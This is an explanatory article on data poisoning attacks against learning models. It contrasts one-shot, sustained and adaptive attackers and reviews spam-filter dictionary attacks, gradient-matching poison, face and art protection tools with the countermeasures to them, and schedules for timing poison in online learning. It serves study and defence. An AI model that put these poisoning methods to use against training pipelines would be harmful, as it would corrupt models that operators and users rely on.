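# One-Shot and Adaptive Data Poisoning: How Retraining Changes the Attacker's Advantage

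## What separates one-shot, sustained and adaptive poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds to that data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Most early research dealt with fixed datasets, where the attacker corrupts part of the data and training runs once. But many models in use are updated every month, week or hour with fresh data, some of it from strangers. Each update gives an attacker another chance to add poison, and gives the operator another chance to remove the effects of earlier poison. Whether retraining helps the attacker or the operator more depends on how the operator updates the model and on what the attacker can do and see between updates.

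One example is SpamBayes, a spam filter that Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed an organisation that runs the filter for all its users and retrains it periodically, say weekly, on all the mail they receive. The training data are the emails and their labels, spam or "ham" (legitimate mail). From these, the filter computes a score for every word. The scores are the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training and uses to classify new input. Before smoothing, a word's score is s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of ham emails that do. The filter combines the scores of an email's most telling words to label it ham, unsure or spam.

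The attacker in this scenario can send emails with any body text, and the organisation correctly labels them as spam and trains on them. The attacker fills each email with an entire English dictionary. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails, and the word "gasket" appears in ten ham emails and no spam, so its score is 0. Adding 101 dictionary emails raises that score to about 0.91, and the same happens to thousands of other uncommon words that legitimate senders use. Nelson and colleagues judged that with this many attack emails, 1% of a training set of 10,000, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter.

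*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammer groups reported masses of spam as "not spam". Bursztein does not report whether the later campaigns drew on what the earlier ones had achieved, so it is unclear whether the attackers were adapting.

### Four ways of keeping a model current

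An update step is the rule that turns the current parameters and some new data into the next parameters. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, write it as θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, zₜ), where θₜ is the parameters at step t and zₜ is the data point that arrives at that step. For example, if a model only estimates an average, its next estimate, leaving out a penalty term, is (1 − η) times the old estimate plus η times the new data point. The learning rate η sets how far one data point can move the model.

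Operators build on this step in four main ways. The simplest is online learning in the strict sense, where the operator makes one pass over a stream, updating the parameters slightly as each email arrives and never training on that email again.

Under a warm start, the operator starts from last week's parameters and trains on this week's mail. Ouyang, Shi and colleagues (2021) define the term this way in *Incremental Learning for Personalized Recommender Systems*, which describes LinkedIn's systems, and warn that such a model tends to overfit the new data and forget the old. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) uses the term more loosely, for a model that starts from yesterday's parameters but trains on old and new data together. That model generalises worse than one trained on the same data from fresh random parameters. In both cases, training starts from the old parameters,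 including any changes that earlier poison made to them.

The two remaining ways discard the old parameters and train from scratch. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) calls them the full-history approach, which retrains on everything collected so far, and the sliding-window approach, which retrains on only the newest data. *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) points out that behaviour that has dropped out of the window may reappear later, when the model no longer recognises it. Against poisoning, the window helps by dropping old attack mail but hurts by dropping old clean mail that would have outweighed the next attack.

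Suppose 100 attack emails arrive in week 3, and the organisation receives 10,000 emails a week in all.

- With one pass or a warm start on new mail, nobody trains on those 100 emails again after week 3. Their effect stays in the parameters, and later clean mail may or may not wear it down.
- With full-history retraining, the emails themselves sit in every later training set, though their share falls from 0.33% in week 3 to 0.05% in week 20.
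- With a four-week window, they are part of training until week 6 and gone in week 7.

Real systems mix update schedules, so an attacker may face several in one product. Ouyang and colleagues describe a recommender that might update its general component monthly and its per-user components daily. Their algorithm alternates quick updates on a day's or an hour's data with periodic retraining on weeks or months of data.

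### Three advantages behind the word "online"

Papers on "online" poisoning often give the attacker several powers at once. Three of them need separating.

One difference is whether the attacker has access at several times. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) considers an attacker who prepares the poison offline, then chooses whether to insert it at the start of training or when the learner updates its model. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes the timing of access with two measures, neither of which depends on whether the attacker observes the model. An attack's duration runs from its first poisoned sample to its last, and its earliness runs from its first poisoned sample to the end of data collection. If the spammer is active from week 3 through week 8 and collection ends in week 10, the duration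 is six weeks and the earliness is eight.

Another is knowledge of the order in which the learner will use the data. Order makes a large difference to a model that updates step by step, but none to SpamBayes, which only counts. In the averaging example with η = 0.1, the last data point has weight 0.1 in the estimate, and one from twenty steps earlier has weight 0.012. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found the same sensitivity in linear classifiers. When only the final model mattered, two of their attacks put most of the poison near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and at the beginning if it fell fast.

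The last is the attacker's ability to observe the learner. The spammer might open an account protected by the same filter and send it test messages. Other attackers read published metrics or see the model's parameters directly. Security frameworks treat this ability as a separate capability. NIST, the US standards institute, lists query access separately from control over the training set, and *FRAME* (2025), a scheme for rating risks to machine-learning systems, has separate entries for how often a model retrains and for the feedback an attacker gets from it.

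Four types of attacker differ on these axes. A one-shot attacker fixes all the poison before training starts. A sustained attacker adds poison repeatedly over time, whether or not it can see the effects. A clairvoyant attacker is an idealised attacker that knows the whole data stream in advance. An adaptive attacker chooses the next poison based on what the learner has done so far.

| Attacker | Poison enters at several times | Knows the order of the data | Observes the learner |
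|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | No | Usually not | No |
| Sustained | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Clairvoyant | Yes | Yes, including future data | No need |
| Adaptive | Yes | Past data only | Yes |

If the update rule is deterministic, a clairvoyant attacker who also knows that rule and the starting parameters can calculate every later state of the model in advance, so they don't need to observe it during training.

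The word "online" is misleading in Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks because it refers to the victim, which learns online. The attacker knows the entire stream and its order, and plans the whole attack by solving one optimisation problem over it. This holds in both of the paper's settings, "semi-online" and "fully-online", which differ in whether the attacker cares about the final model or about every model along the way. A year later, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) kept the two names but changed what the attacker knows and can do. Its fully-online attacker knows the stream only up to the present and can add poison only at positions fixed beforehand.

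Later authors disagree about how to classify the 2018 attack. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) calls it clairvoyant. Bose and colleagues call it dynamic, meaning that the adversary observes the learner and reacts, and cite it as evidence that such attacks can be stronger than static ones. By the 2018 paper's own definitions, Zhang and colleagues are right. In the 2018 experiment, the best online attack beat a baseline that replaced points at random positions in the stream with ones from a method built for offline learners. This is evidence that an attacker gains from knowing the order of the data and the kind of learner, but not that it gains from observing the learner and reacting.

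"Adaptive" and "dynamic" also have other meanings. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), an adaptive attack is one redesigned to get past a known defence, which a one-shot attacker can also do. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classes changing triggers as dynamic, where a trigger is the pattern in an input that sets off a planted behaviour. In statistics, *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) uses "adaptive" for an adversary that sees the sample before corrupting it and "oblivious" for one that does not. This meaning concerns knowledge of the data, and *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) shows that such knowledge can be an advantage even when the attacker acts only once.

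### Returning without looking

A model that keeps learning does not necessarily face a sustained attack. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies continual learning, where one model trains on a sequence of tasks and tries to retain the earlier ones. Its attacker can poison the data of only one task and never has access to the model. By contrast, Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume an attacker who can poison many tasks and knows the model's current state each time.

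A sustained attacker who doesn't observe the model falls between the one-shot and adaptive attackers. For example, a spammer might write twenty batches of 100 dictionary emails in advance and send one batch every Monday. An adaptive spammer writes Monday's batch on Sunday night, after checking which test messages got through. Zhang and colleagues describe the adaptive attacker's plan as a policy, a function that takes the current model and the incoming data point and returns the poisoned point. A blind schedule is a policy that ignores the model, so the best adaptive attacker can do at least as well as the best blind one with the same budget and prior knowledge, though how much better is an open question in each case.

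Observing the model does not automatically help an attacker, either. In a small clustering test by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker tried to minimize an objective that stood at 3643 with no attack. A greedy attacker, who saw the model at every step but considered only the immediate effect, reduced it to 3372. An attacker who saw the model and planned ahead reached 1265, and the clairvoyant attacker, who knew the future data, reached 1256. Planning accounted for most of the reduction, and knowing the future data added little. No attacker in the test planned ahead without seeing either the model or the future data, so the test does not measure the value of observing the model.

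Later comparisons need that missing attacker. If an adaptive attacker beats a one-shot attacker, the gain may come from poisoning repeatedly or from observing the results, and the two call for different defences. Hiding the filter's verdicts would hinder the adaptive spammer but not the one who follows the Monday schedule.

### The poisoning budget

Every such comparison also depends on the poisoning budget, which limits how many data points the attacker may change, or by how much. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) separates poisoning from noise by the attacker's prescribed budget and free choice of targets; under noise, the examples the adversary may change are selected at random. The poisoning model used by Bose and colleagues does not fit this distinction, because the attacker chooses the content of the poison but can tamper with each incoming point only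 with a fixed probability ε.

Researchers limit the attacker in different ways. Wang and Chaudhuri allow changes to at most K examples in the stream. Zhang and colleagues set no fixed limit but penalise each change according to its size, and the attacker chooses how to weigh that penalty against progress towards the goal. Hu and Duan limit both the number of poisoned tasks, K, and the size of the disturbance in each, M, so an attacker who can poison more tasks can also add more poison in total. Wang and Feizi limit time but not the number of poisoned samples, arguing that someone who can post 100 bad samples online can usually post more.

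The unit used to measure an attack can make it look smaller than it is. In the SpamBayes experiments, when dictionary emails made up only 2% of messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

A fair test gives each attacker the same total budget, because otherwise it may measure only volume. The Monday spammer sends 2,000 emails over twenty weeks. That spammer would probably beat a one-shot attacker who sends 100, but the result wouldn't show whether repetition helped. The one-shot attacker should also get 2,000 emails. Wang and Chaudhuri did this in their comparison by giving the baselines the same budget K as the online attacks.

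One-shot and sustained attacks can differ in how visible they are even when they use the same number of emails. Two thousand attack emails sent in a single week make up a fifth of that week's mail, which an administrator might notice, while 100 a week for 20 weeks make up 1%. The comparison also depends on when the filter is tested. A test in week 1 favours the spammer who sent everything at once. With a four-week training window, those emails are gone by week 5, so a test in week 20 favours the spammer who kept sending.

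## How a one-shot attack works and what committing early costs

A one-shot attacker chooses the poison before training starts, so the choice depends on predicting what training will do with it. Researchers write this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose Δ to maximise G(θ*(Δ)), where θ*(Δ) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D, Δ)

Δ is the poison, within the attacker's budget, and D is the rest of the training data. The training loss L measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the data it trains on. The victim solves the inner problem by training, which produces the model θ*(Δ). In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the poison whose resulting model scores highest on G, the attacker's goal.

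If the model only estimates an average, the attacker can calculate the poison by hand. Suppose there are 99 clean numbers with an average of 10, and the attacker can add one number and wants the estimate to be 11. The attacker should add 110, because (99 × 10 + 110) / 100 = 11. But if the clean numbers average 9, the same poison gives an estimate of 10.01. If the victim uses the median instead of the mean, the poison has almost no effect. An attacker who saw the estimate of 10.01 could add a second number, but a one-shot attacker has to guess the other data and the training method correctly in advance. With a neural network, the attacker must also guess the architecture, meaning the type and arrangement of the network's layers.

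### Gradient matching

No formula gives θ*(Δ) for a deep network, so scoring a candidate poison exactly would mean training a network on it. An earlier method, MetaPoison, approximated this by simulating a few training steps on 24 networks, which took as much computation as almost 8,900 passes over the training data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced an approximation that takes much less computation and needs only one trained network.

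The attacker wants the victim's network to misclassify one particular picture, say a photo of an otter, as a dog. Training on the otter photo with the label "dog" would teach the network this error, but the attacker can only make slight changes to a few training images, and their labels stay correct. An image's gradient determines the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels of some dog photos until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled otter photo would. Each time the victim trains on those dog photos, the network also moves towards classifying the otter as a dog.

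Geiping and colleagues proved that if the two directions stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, every step brings the attacker closer to the goal. But the attacker can align them only for the one network at hand, and has to hope they stay aligned at the parameters the victim's training passes through. They often did. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million images, the attacker changed 0.05% of the images by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. A newly trained network then made the intended mistake 80% of the time.

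In that test, the attacker knew the victim's architecture but not its random starting parameters or the order of its data. In other tests, the attack worked less often when the attacker guessed wrong about how the victim would train. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, an attack that changed 1% of the images always worked if the victim trained on the images as they were. When the victim randomly cropped and flipped them, which is common practice, success fell to 32.5%. It rose to 91% when the attacker simulated the cropping and flipping while designing the poison.

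The attack's success also depended on the victim's architecture. In a harder benchmark, poison designed on a ResNet-18 network worked 45% of the time against the same architecture, 36% against MobileNet-V2 and 8% against VGG11. When Geiping and colleagues designed the poison on a mix of all three, success against VGG11 rose to 35%. They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that does not disclose its architecture. The attacker's label was the top prediction in one of five runs and among the top five predictions in all of them.

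A one-shot attacker can hedge by designing against several possible victim models, as long as the real victim resembles one of them. Such a resemblance is plausible when training happens next month, but much less so for data that stays useful for decades.

### Photographs that nobody can take back

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies poison of this kind. The roles are unusual because the "attacker" is a person who posts photos online and doesn't want to be identified from them, while the "defender" is a company that scrapes photos from the web, labels them by identity and builds a facial recognition system.

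Two free tools, Fawkes (July 2020) and LowKey (January 2021), let people poison their own photos before posting them. In a facial recognition system, a network called a feature extractor turns each photo into a list of numbers, and the system identifies a new photo by finding the stored photo whose numbers are closest. The tools make small pixel changes that move a photo's numbers far from those of the original. When the police or a stalker later take an ordinary photo of the same person, the closest match should be a photo of someone else. The tools' designers can't see the extractor a company uses, so they optimise the changes against known extractors and hope the changes also work on others.

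Earlier work had judged such tools by what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call a static game, which is the two-level problem played once. The user perturbs a set of photos, the trainer trains once on them, and the user wins if the model misclassifies an unperturbed photo and the perturbations were small enough to go unnoticed.

They instead propose a dynamic game that runs in rounds. In each round, the user posts new photos, possibly poisoned with a newer tool, and the trainer may use any method then available to train on everything collected so far. The user is now a sustained attacker, but each photo is still a one-shot attack because the user can't change the trainer's copy. The user also can't easily become adaptive, because the trainer keeps the model private and the user never learns whether the poison worked.

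The trainer can win this game with a retroactive defence. Suppose that in 2026 the trainer finds a method that resists every tool people used up to 2023. The trainer then builds the system from photos collected up to 2023 and ignores newer ones. Switching to a far better tool in 2024 doesn't protect the user, because faces change slowly and the old photos are enough to recognise them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. They conclude that there can be no arms race here, because the trainer needs only one model that the old photos fail to fool while the face is still recognisable.

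A trainer who doesn't want to wait can use an adaptive defence. The perturbation tools are public, so the trainer can run them on photos of other people and train the extractor to produce similar numbers for the clean and perturbed versions of the same face. This is easier than defending against an attacker who responds to the model, because the perturbations on the scraped photos can no longer change.

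### How the tools did on FaceScrub

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both defences on FaceScrub, a set of over 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They treated 20 of the celebrities as the user, one at a time. Each time, they perturbed all of that person's training photos and measured how often the system misidentified the person's other, unperturbed photos.

The tools worked against WebFace, an ordinary extractor, with error rates of 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for unprotected ones. After the trainer adapted the extractor to the tools, protected users had an error rate no higher than the average user's. A separate detector identified perturbed photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a trainer could discard them wherever clean photos of the same person existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool with secret randomness for each user might block this kind of adaptation,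 but they consider designing one an open problem, and it would still be vulnerable to a trainer who waits.

To test the waiting strategy, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey against extractors whose trainers had no knowledge of either tool. The original Fawkes failed against all of them except WebFace, the one it was designed to fool. Version 1.0, from April 2021, produced a 100% error rate on its own target and also worked against several older extractors, but failed against MagFace (March 2021). LowKey did better, fooling MagFace as well, but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP, a general image model from January 2021, that they had adapted to faces. That system's error rate was 16% with LowKey's poison and about 8% on clean data.

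The release dates weaken their claim that these results show better models defeating the tools within a year. The original Fawkes also failed against extractors that predated it, so the trainer didn't have to wait for a newer one. The version of Fawkes that did transfer to other extractors came out a month after the model that beat it. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, although the adapted version of CLIP also used a technique for blending old and new parameters that was new in 2021. The results do show that a tool can fail against a model its designers did not anticipate, whether or not that model is newer.

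Radiya-Dixit and colleagues more directly tested the effect of waiting in a side experiment on ImageNet. They perturbed images to fool four networks from 2015 or earlier, then tested later networks on the same images.

| Network | Published | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107 | July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
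| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ViT-16 | October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The perturbations became much less effective over five years, though unevenly, and they still reduced even the best network's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The networks classified these images but did not train on them, so the experiment measures how long a perturbation keeps fooling new models. Fawkes and LowKey depend on that lasting effect.

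Switching to better poison did not make up for photos already posted with weaker poison. When a user had half their photos perturbed with the original Fawkes and half with version 1.0, the error rate on the system that version 1.0 targeted was 6%, down from 100% when all the photos used the new version. The system looks for the closest stored photo, so a few photos with ineffective poison are enough to identify the person. Even a single unprotected photo greatly weakened the protection. The otter attack needed to poison a fraction of a percent of the training set, whereas this one needs to poison nearly every photo of the user, including those that friends post and those from before the tools existed.

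A trainer might hesitate to switch to a more robust model if it were less accurate for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running MagFace first and using the robust model only when MagFace's prediction had low confidence, which happened for under 2% of clean photos. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

### Later tools for protecting art

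The University of Chicago lab that made Fawkes later made tools for artists. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*, this began when an artist named Van Deun wrote to ask whether Fawkes could protect art as well as faces. Glaze, from 2023, makes small changes to an artwork so that an image generator trained on it picks up a different style. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a more aggressive tool, which corrupts what a generator draws for a chosen prompt. A generator may train on billions of images, but only a small share relate to any one prompt.

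Tests from 2024 to 2026 mostly support the argument about committing first. The evidence is stronger for the part about trainers who adapt than for the part about trainers who wait.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. Their most effective countermeasure, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the protected image, then runs it through a standard program for enlarging images, which removes the noise and much of the protection. They trained one generator on the cleaned images and another on unprotected originals, and asked people which produced better pictures. If the protection had no effect left, people would choose the generator trained on cleaned images 50% of the time. The median was above 40% for each of the three tools.

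The forger did not have to wait, because the software already existed when the tools came out. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets these methods, but an artist can't apply it to copies that others have already downloaded.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive defence much like the one from 2021. They ran the public tools to produce examples, learned what the perturbations look like, and then removed them from other images. Their system detected 99.98% of Nightshade images with no false alarms, and they report that it also works against Glaze. Detection alone might suit an artist who only wants to stay out of the training set, since the trainer could drop the image, but removing the poison lets the trainer use the image anyway.

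LightShed may not work equally well on every tool. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tried it on images protected with Mist and trained a generator on the results, as described in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. In a small user study, participants preferred pictures from a generator trained on unprotected images in over 85% of comparisons. The researchers had more success with general image models and a plain instruction such as "Denoise this image".

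One experiment compares how well older and newer models remove the same protection. UnGANable, a tool from 2023, perturbs photos of faces so that forgers can't easily manipulate them. After the photos were cleaned with Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, forgers could reproduce the person's identity in 63% of cases. With Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, this rose to 78%. Waiting for the newer model helped forgers, but ordinary blurring also reached 63%, so most of the weakness was there from the start. Newer models were also not always better. On one watermark, an older model removed every detectable trace, while a newer one left 26% of the images identifiable.

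Pleimling and colleagues also let the protector anticipate the cleaning by including one of the cleaning models when designing the perturbation. For UnGANable, only 17% of the 17 images tested survived the cleaning. For SIREN, a tool that marks images so their owner can trace unauthorised training, none did. Knowing the countermeasure in advance did little to help the protector, at least when used this way.

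The main evidence on the other side is *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested six protection methods on 300 artworks. After noisy upscaling, the best single method at full strength still protected between 47% and 55% of the artworks, depending on the measure. But an artwork counted as "protected" at a threshold where raters found about half of the imitations unusable, and an imitator can always generate more. At least one of the six methods is also newer than noisy upscaling, so the test doesn't show how well a protection withstands later countermeasures. The study did not include Glaze or Nightshade.

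Their software reduces the guesswork by predicting, before an artist posts an artwork, whether it will stay protected. Under noisy upscaling and by one measure of style, 74% of the artworks it passed stayed protected, compared with 33% of those it warned about. An artist could keep those offline. But the prediction only covers countermeasures its developers already know, and a posted image also has to withstand later ones.

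### Where waiting does not help the trainer

The retroactive defence works for a trainer who has kept the old data, wants to recognise something that changes slowly, and can wait. A company that scrapes faces or copies an artist's existing style fits this description well, but many other victims of poisoning do not.

Spam and legitimate mail both change over time, so a SpamBayes filter trained in 2026 only on mail from 2021 would miss much of the new spam, even with a better training method. The organisation that runs the filter therefore has to train on recent mail, which may contain recent poison. If it uses a sliding window, it also discards the old mail. If a facial recognition company discarded old photos in the same way, a user who switched to a better tool could become protected again once the older photos were gone.

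Time matters most when the attacker needs to succeed only once. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker poisons its training data so that it will label one particular suitcase as safe. If the suitcase gets through in March, switching to a robust model in April doesn't undo the attack. Similarly, an attacker who uses a backdoor before the next update doesn't need it to survive that update. These attackers still have to commit early and guess the architecture, the other data and the training method, but their guesses only have to hold for one model, whereas the person in the photographs has to be right about every model for decades.

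The trainer can also be the one who commits first. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that this happens when people change their appearance when the camera takes the picture, instead of altering the photos they post, because they can adapt to a model the trainer has already chosen. Something similar happens in one-pass online learning if the operator keeps none of the data. The operator can't retrain on old points with a better method, while an adaptive attacker can respond to each update.

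## Choosing poison step by step against a learner that keeps updating

A model that learns from a stream makes many small updates to its parameters, each based on the data that has just arrived. The attacker can therefore choose when to insert the poison as well as what it contains. Wang and Chaudhuri worked out how to make both choices against a simple learner when the attacker knows the whole stream in advance.

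Their victim is a linear classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes. An input x is a list of numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. The weights w are the model's parameters, and the learner updates them by online gradient descent:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ (∇ℓ(wₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) + ∇Ω(wₜ))

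Here ℓ is the loss on only the newest example, and Ω is a penalty on large weights. The gradient ∇ points in the direction of fastest increase, so the learner steps in the opposite direction. The learning rate ηₜ can change from step to step.

In the semi-online setting, the attacker maximises the final model's error rate, f(w_T), where T is the length of the stream. A spammer planning one big campaign for the day training ends has this goal. In the fully-online setting, the model is in use while it learns, and the attacker maximises the sum of its error rates, f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(w_T), as a spammer would who wants mail to get through every day. In both settings the attacker can change at most K examples, and the learner forces every input number into the range from −1 to 1 so that the attacker can't succeed just by using very large values.

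### Tracing one example's effect through later updates

An error rate changes in jumps, so the attacker cannot use its gradient to choose poison. Wang and Chaudhuri replace the error rate with a smooth loss. Maximising that loss can leave the attacker stuck with a classifier that puts everything in one class, so they instead flip the labels of 200 held-out examples and look for poison that makes the model fit the flipped labels.

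The attacker then needs to know how the score F(wₜ) of a model would change if an earlier example xᵢ were slightly different. That example affects the next model directly and all later models only through that one. By the chain rule of calculus, its total effect is a product:

∂F(wₜ)/∂xᵢ = ∂F(wₜ)/∂wₜ · ∂wₜ/∂wₜ₋₁ ··· ∂wᵢ₊₂/∂wᵢ₊₁ · ∂wᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ

The last factor is how far the example moved the model when it arrived. Each middle factor is how much of that shift remains after one more update, and the first factor is how much the remaining shift matters to the attacker. In the earlier averaging example with a learning rate of 0.1, every middle factor is 0.9, so about 12% of a shift is left after twenty more data points.

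For the classifier, each middle factor depends on the example that arrived at that step and on the weights at the time. The attacker therefore needs the later examples to calculate the product, which is why the method requires a clairvoyant attacker. The products for different examples share most of their factors, so an attacker with the full stream can calculate them with little compute by working backwards from the final model and reusing the shared factors.

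### Where in the stream the poison goes

The attacker still has to decide which K examples to change. With 400 examples and K = 40, there are about 10⁵⁵ possible sets, too many to try. Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts.

- **Incremental Attack.** The attacker calculates the gradient for every example in the stream, slightly changes the one with the largest gradient, and recalculates. This continues until K different examples have changed or the gains stop. It is slow, and it can get stuck where no small change helps.
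- **Interval Attack.** The attacker changes K examples in a row. They slide this block along the stream, optimise its contents at each position and keep the best result.
- **Teach-and-Reinforce Attack.** The attacker spends a share α of the budget on the very first examples, then spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream. With K = 40 and α = 0.25, this means the first 10 examples and then every 13th. The attacker tries α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keeps the best.

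In the Incremental Attack, the attacker may adjust example 12 after adjusting example 380. This is impossible with a live stream, because the learner has already used example 12 by the time example 380 arrives.

Wang and Chaudhuri tested the attacks on four datasets: artificial points from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, pictures of sandals and boots from Fashion-MNIST, and emails from Spambase. Each stream had 400 examples. The learner started from a classifier trained on separate clean data and was over 90% accurate without an attack. Depending on the experiment, its learning rate stayed constant, fell slowly (in proportion to 1/√t) or fell quickly (1/t).

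| Attacker's goal | Learning rate | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-Reinforce: best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | Constant | End | End | 0 |
| Final model | Slow decay | End | End | 0 |
| Final model | Fast decay | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| All models | Constant | Start or spread out | Start | 0.25 or 0.75 |
| All models | Slow decay | Start or spread out | Start | 0 or 0.75 |
| All models | Fast decay | Start | Start | 0.75 |

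Where the table has two entries, the result depended on the dataset. The attacks put more poison at the start for the artificial data and Spambase than for the two image datasets.

The averaging model shows roughly why the learning rate matters so much. Suppose it processes 400 numbers with the learning rates that Wang and Chaudhuri used for MNIST. Each number's weight in the final estimate is the learning rate at its step times the fraction that remains after the later updates.

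| Learning rate at step t | Weight of the first number | Weight of the last number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (constant) | 0.0007 | 0.005 |
| 0.1/√t (slow decay) | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| 0.25/t (fast decay) | 0.061 | 0.0006 |

With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, later updates shrink the effect of early poison, so an attacker who cares about the final model waits. With a fast-falling rate, the first number counts about a hundred times as much as the last, because the later steps are too small to undo it. These weights are only a guide for classifiers, where the effect of early examples fades at a speed that depends on the data, but they match the pattern in the attacks. If the attacker cares about every model along the way, early poison has a further advantage, since it can affect all 400 models while the last example affects only one.

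The Incremental and Interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most when damage was measured across every model in the sequence. The attacks were highly effective on every dataset except the artificial one. Learners whose learning rates fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and the final model was easier to attack than the whole sequence. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that both weaknesses arise because the attacked model depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest, but did not test, predicting with the average of the weights from the second half of the stream so far.

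A falling learning rate therefore protects a mature model against late poison, but it makes the start of the stream more valuable to an attacker. By the same logic, resetting the learning rate at every data refresh creates a new sensitive period each time, although Wang and Chaudhuri tested only single streams.

### An attacker who does not know the future

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows future data. At each step, the attacker sees a new clean data point and the learner's current parameters, then replaces the point with a poisoned one. The learner updates before the next point arrives. They stress in the 2020 version of their paper that the attacker can't go back and change earlier points.

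They treat this as a control problem, like steering a car towards a target despite disturbances. Here the attacker steers the learner, and the clean data are the disturbances. The problem has four parts.

- The **state** is the pair (θₜ, zₜ), meaning the learner's current parameters and the clean data point that has just arrived.
- The **action** is aₜ, the data point that the attacker passes on to the learner. Leaving the data alone means choosing aₜ = zₜ.
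- The **running cost** is g = λ·g_nef(θₜ) + g_per(zₜ, aₜ). The "nefarious" cost g_nef is high when the model is far from what the attacker wants, and the perturbation cost g_per is high when the attacker changes the data a lot. The attacker picks λ to balance the two.
- The **discounted total** is g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of the same cost today.

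The attacker wants the policy, or rule for choosing actions from states, with the lowest expected total. Finding it exactly would require knowing the probability distribution of the incoming data. The attacker doesn't know this distribution, but can estimate it from the points that have arrived so far. Zhang and colleagues then use a standard engineering method called model predictive control:

1. Draw an imaginary future of h data points from those already seen.
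2. Calculate the sequence of h poisoned points that would work best in that future.
3. Pass on only the first of them.
4. When the next real data point arrives, look at the model again and make a new plan.

The predicted future is always wrong in its details, but these errors do limited harm to the attack because the attacker carries out only one step of each plan.

Their other attack uses reinforcement learning to learn a policy by trial and error. The attacker trains the policy once on simulated streams before the attack, then uses it to pick each poisoned point with very little computation. The attacker doesn't need the formula for the learner's update. Zhang and colleagues recommend replanning for moderate-sized problems where the learner updates rarely, say once a day, and the trained policy when updates come too fast for planning.

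### Why spending early pays

The small clustering test mentioned earlier shows how planning helps the attacker. The learner keeps two centres, and each new number pulls the nearer centre slightly towards it. The clean numbers come from two groups, around −1 and +1. The centres start at −2 and +2, so clean data will pull them inwards, but the attacker wants to move them outwards to −3 and +3. The learning rate is 0.01, λ is 10, γ is 0.99 and the stream lasts 500 steps.

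At the start, each centre is 1 unit from the target the attacker has set for it. The nefarious cost is the sum of the squared distances, weighted by 10, so it adds 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 per step. Without an attack, the centres drift towards −1 and +1, where each is 2 units from its target and the cost adds 10 × (4 + 4) = 80 per step.

| Attacker | Discounted total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
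| Greedy | 3372 |
| Replanning at every step | 1265 |
| Policy trained in advance | 1267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 |

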